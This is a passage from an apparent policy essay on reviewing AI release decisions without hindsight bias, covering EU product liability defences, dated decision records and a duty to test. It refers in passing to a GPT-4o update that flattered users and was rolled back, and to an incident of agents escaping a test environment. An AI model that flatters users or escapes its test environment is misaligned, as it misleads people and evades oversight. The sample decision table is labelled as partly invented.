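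The case is harder if the injury happened in April, before the researchers' discovery. The wording could mean that a discovery at any time while the developer has control defeats the defence. But judging an April injury by what was learned in June would be temporal leakage, and courts will have to decide whether the directive allows it. Published weights raise another doubt, because a developer can offer a corrected version but can't make people install it.

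The directive also limits hindsight, because a better version released later doesn't by itself make the old one defective. However, a recall is among the circumstances that courts must consider. Leaving a harmful update in place would expose more people to harm and the developer to more claims, even if the developer worries that withdrawing it would look like an admission.

Member states can remove the state-of-knowledge defence by keeping existing national rules that make manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects, or by introducing such rules for specific kinds of product if this is proportionate and in the public interest. Under the previous directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence generally, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. A developer selling across the EU can't assume the defence will be available everywhere.

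### A dated record of each decision

A record of what people expected at the time is more reliable than their later memory of it. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the probability of events such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

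At each gate, a developer should therefore write down what it knows, what it expects and who disagrees. The table shows what such a record could have contained for the GPT-4o update. Details missing from OpenAI's accounts are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence, with the date it became available | Offline tests, 14 April: good. A/B test, 22 April: users prefer the new version |
| Known gaps | No test for sycophancy |
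| Dissent, in the dissenter's own words | "Feels off, too eager to agree", 17 April |
| Follow-up on the dissent | Two testers to spend three days looking for flattery |
| Forecast | 5% chance of a rollback within two weeks |
| Decision and reasons | Launch or wait, who decided, and why they accepted or overruled the dissent |

One rollback wouldn't prove that a forecast of a 5% chance of rollback was wrong. Over 40 launches with the same forecast, about two rollbacks would be normal, and eight would be strong evidence of overconfidence. A record of dissent also shows how often testers object to updates that turn out well. OpenAI needed to know this to interpret its testers' unease.

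Reviewers should read the file on a decision before they learn the outcome. If the outcome is already well known, they should at least study the reasons for the decision first. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which drawing attention to decision-makers' intentions reduced outcome bias. *Trust the process not the product* (2019), guidance from the Colorado Division of Probation Services based on Baron and Hershey's study, similarly advises reviewers to consider what was known at the time before giving feedback. Developers should also review some successful launches, because they can learn as much from a careless decision that happened to turn out well as from a failure.

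Candid records carry a legal risk. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the EU directive lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. Staff may therefore hesitate to write down their doubts. But a company without records will struggle to show that it took a warning seriously, so regulators should require the records instead of leaving each company to weigh the risk.

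### Does this standard reward ignorance?

If reviewers judge a company only by what it knew, a company that tests less can be blamed for less. OpenAI, for example, had never measured sycophancy, so it had no results to ignore. Judging by the full information set closes part of this loophole because it includes results that nobody read, but it still leaves out tests that nobody ran.

A duty to investigate would require a company to run any test whose likely benefit, judged at the time, exceeded its cost. Skipping such a test would be a fault even if the release went well. The duty would also grow with experience. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, a developer has less excuse for not checking whether its agents can escape a test environment.

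Hindsight can also distort judgments about which tests a developer should have run, because the missing test often looks obvious after a failure. Before a launch, a developer could name a hundred possible faults but have time to test for only twenty. The developer or its regulator should therefore set a minimum list of tests for each gate in advance, and the developer should record why it left out any other test that staff proposed. A reviewer can then judge the choice of tests by the reasons given at the time.
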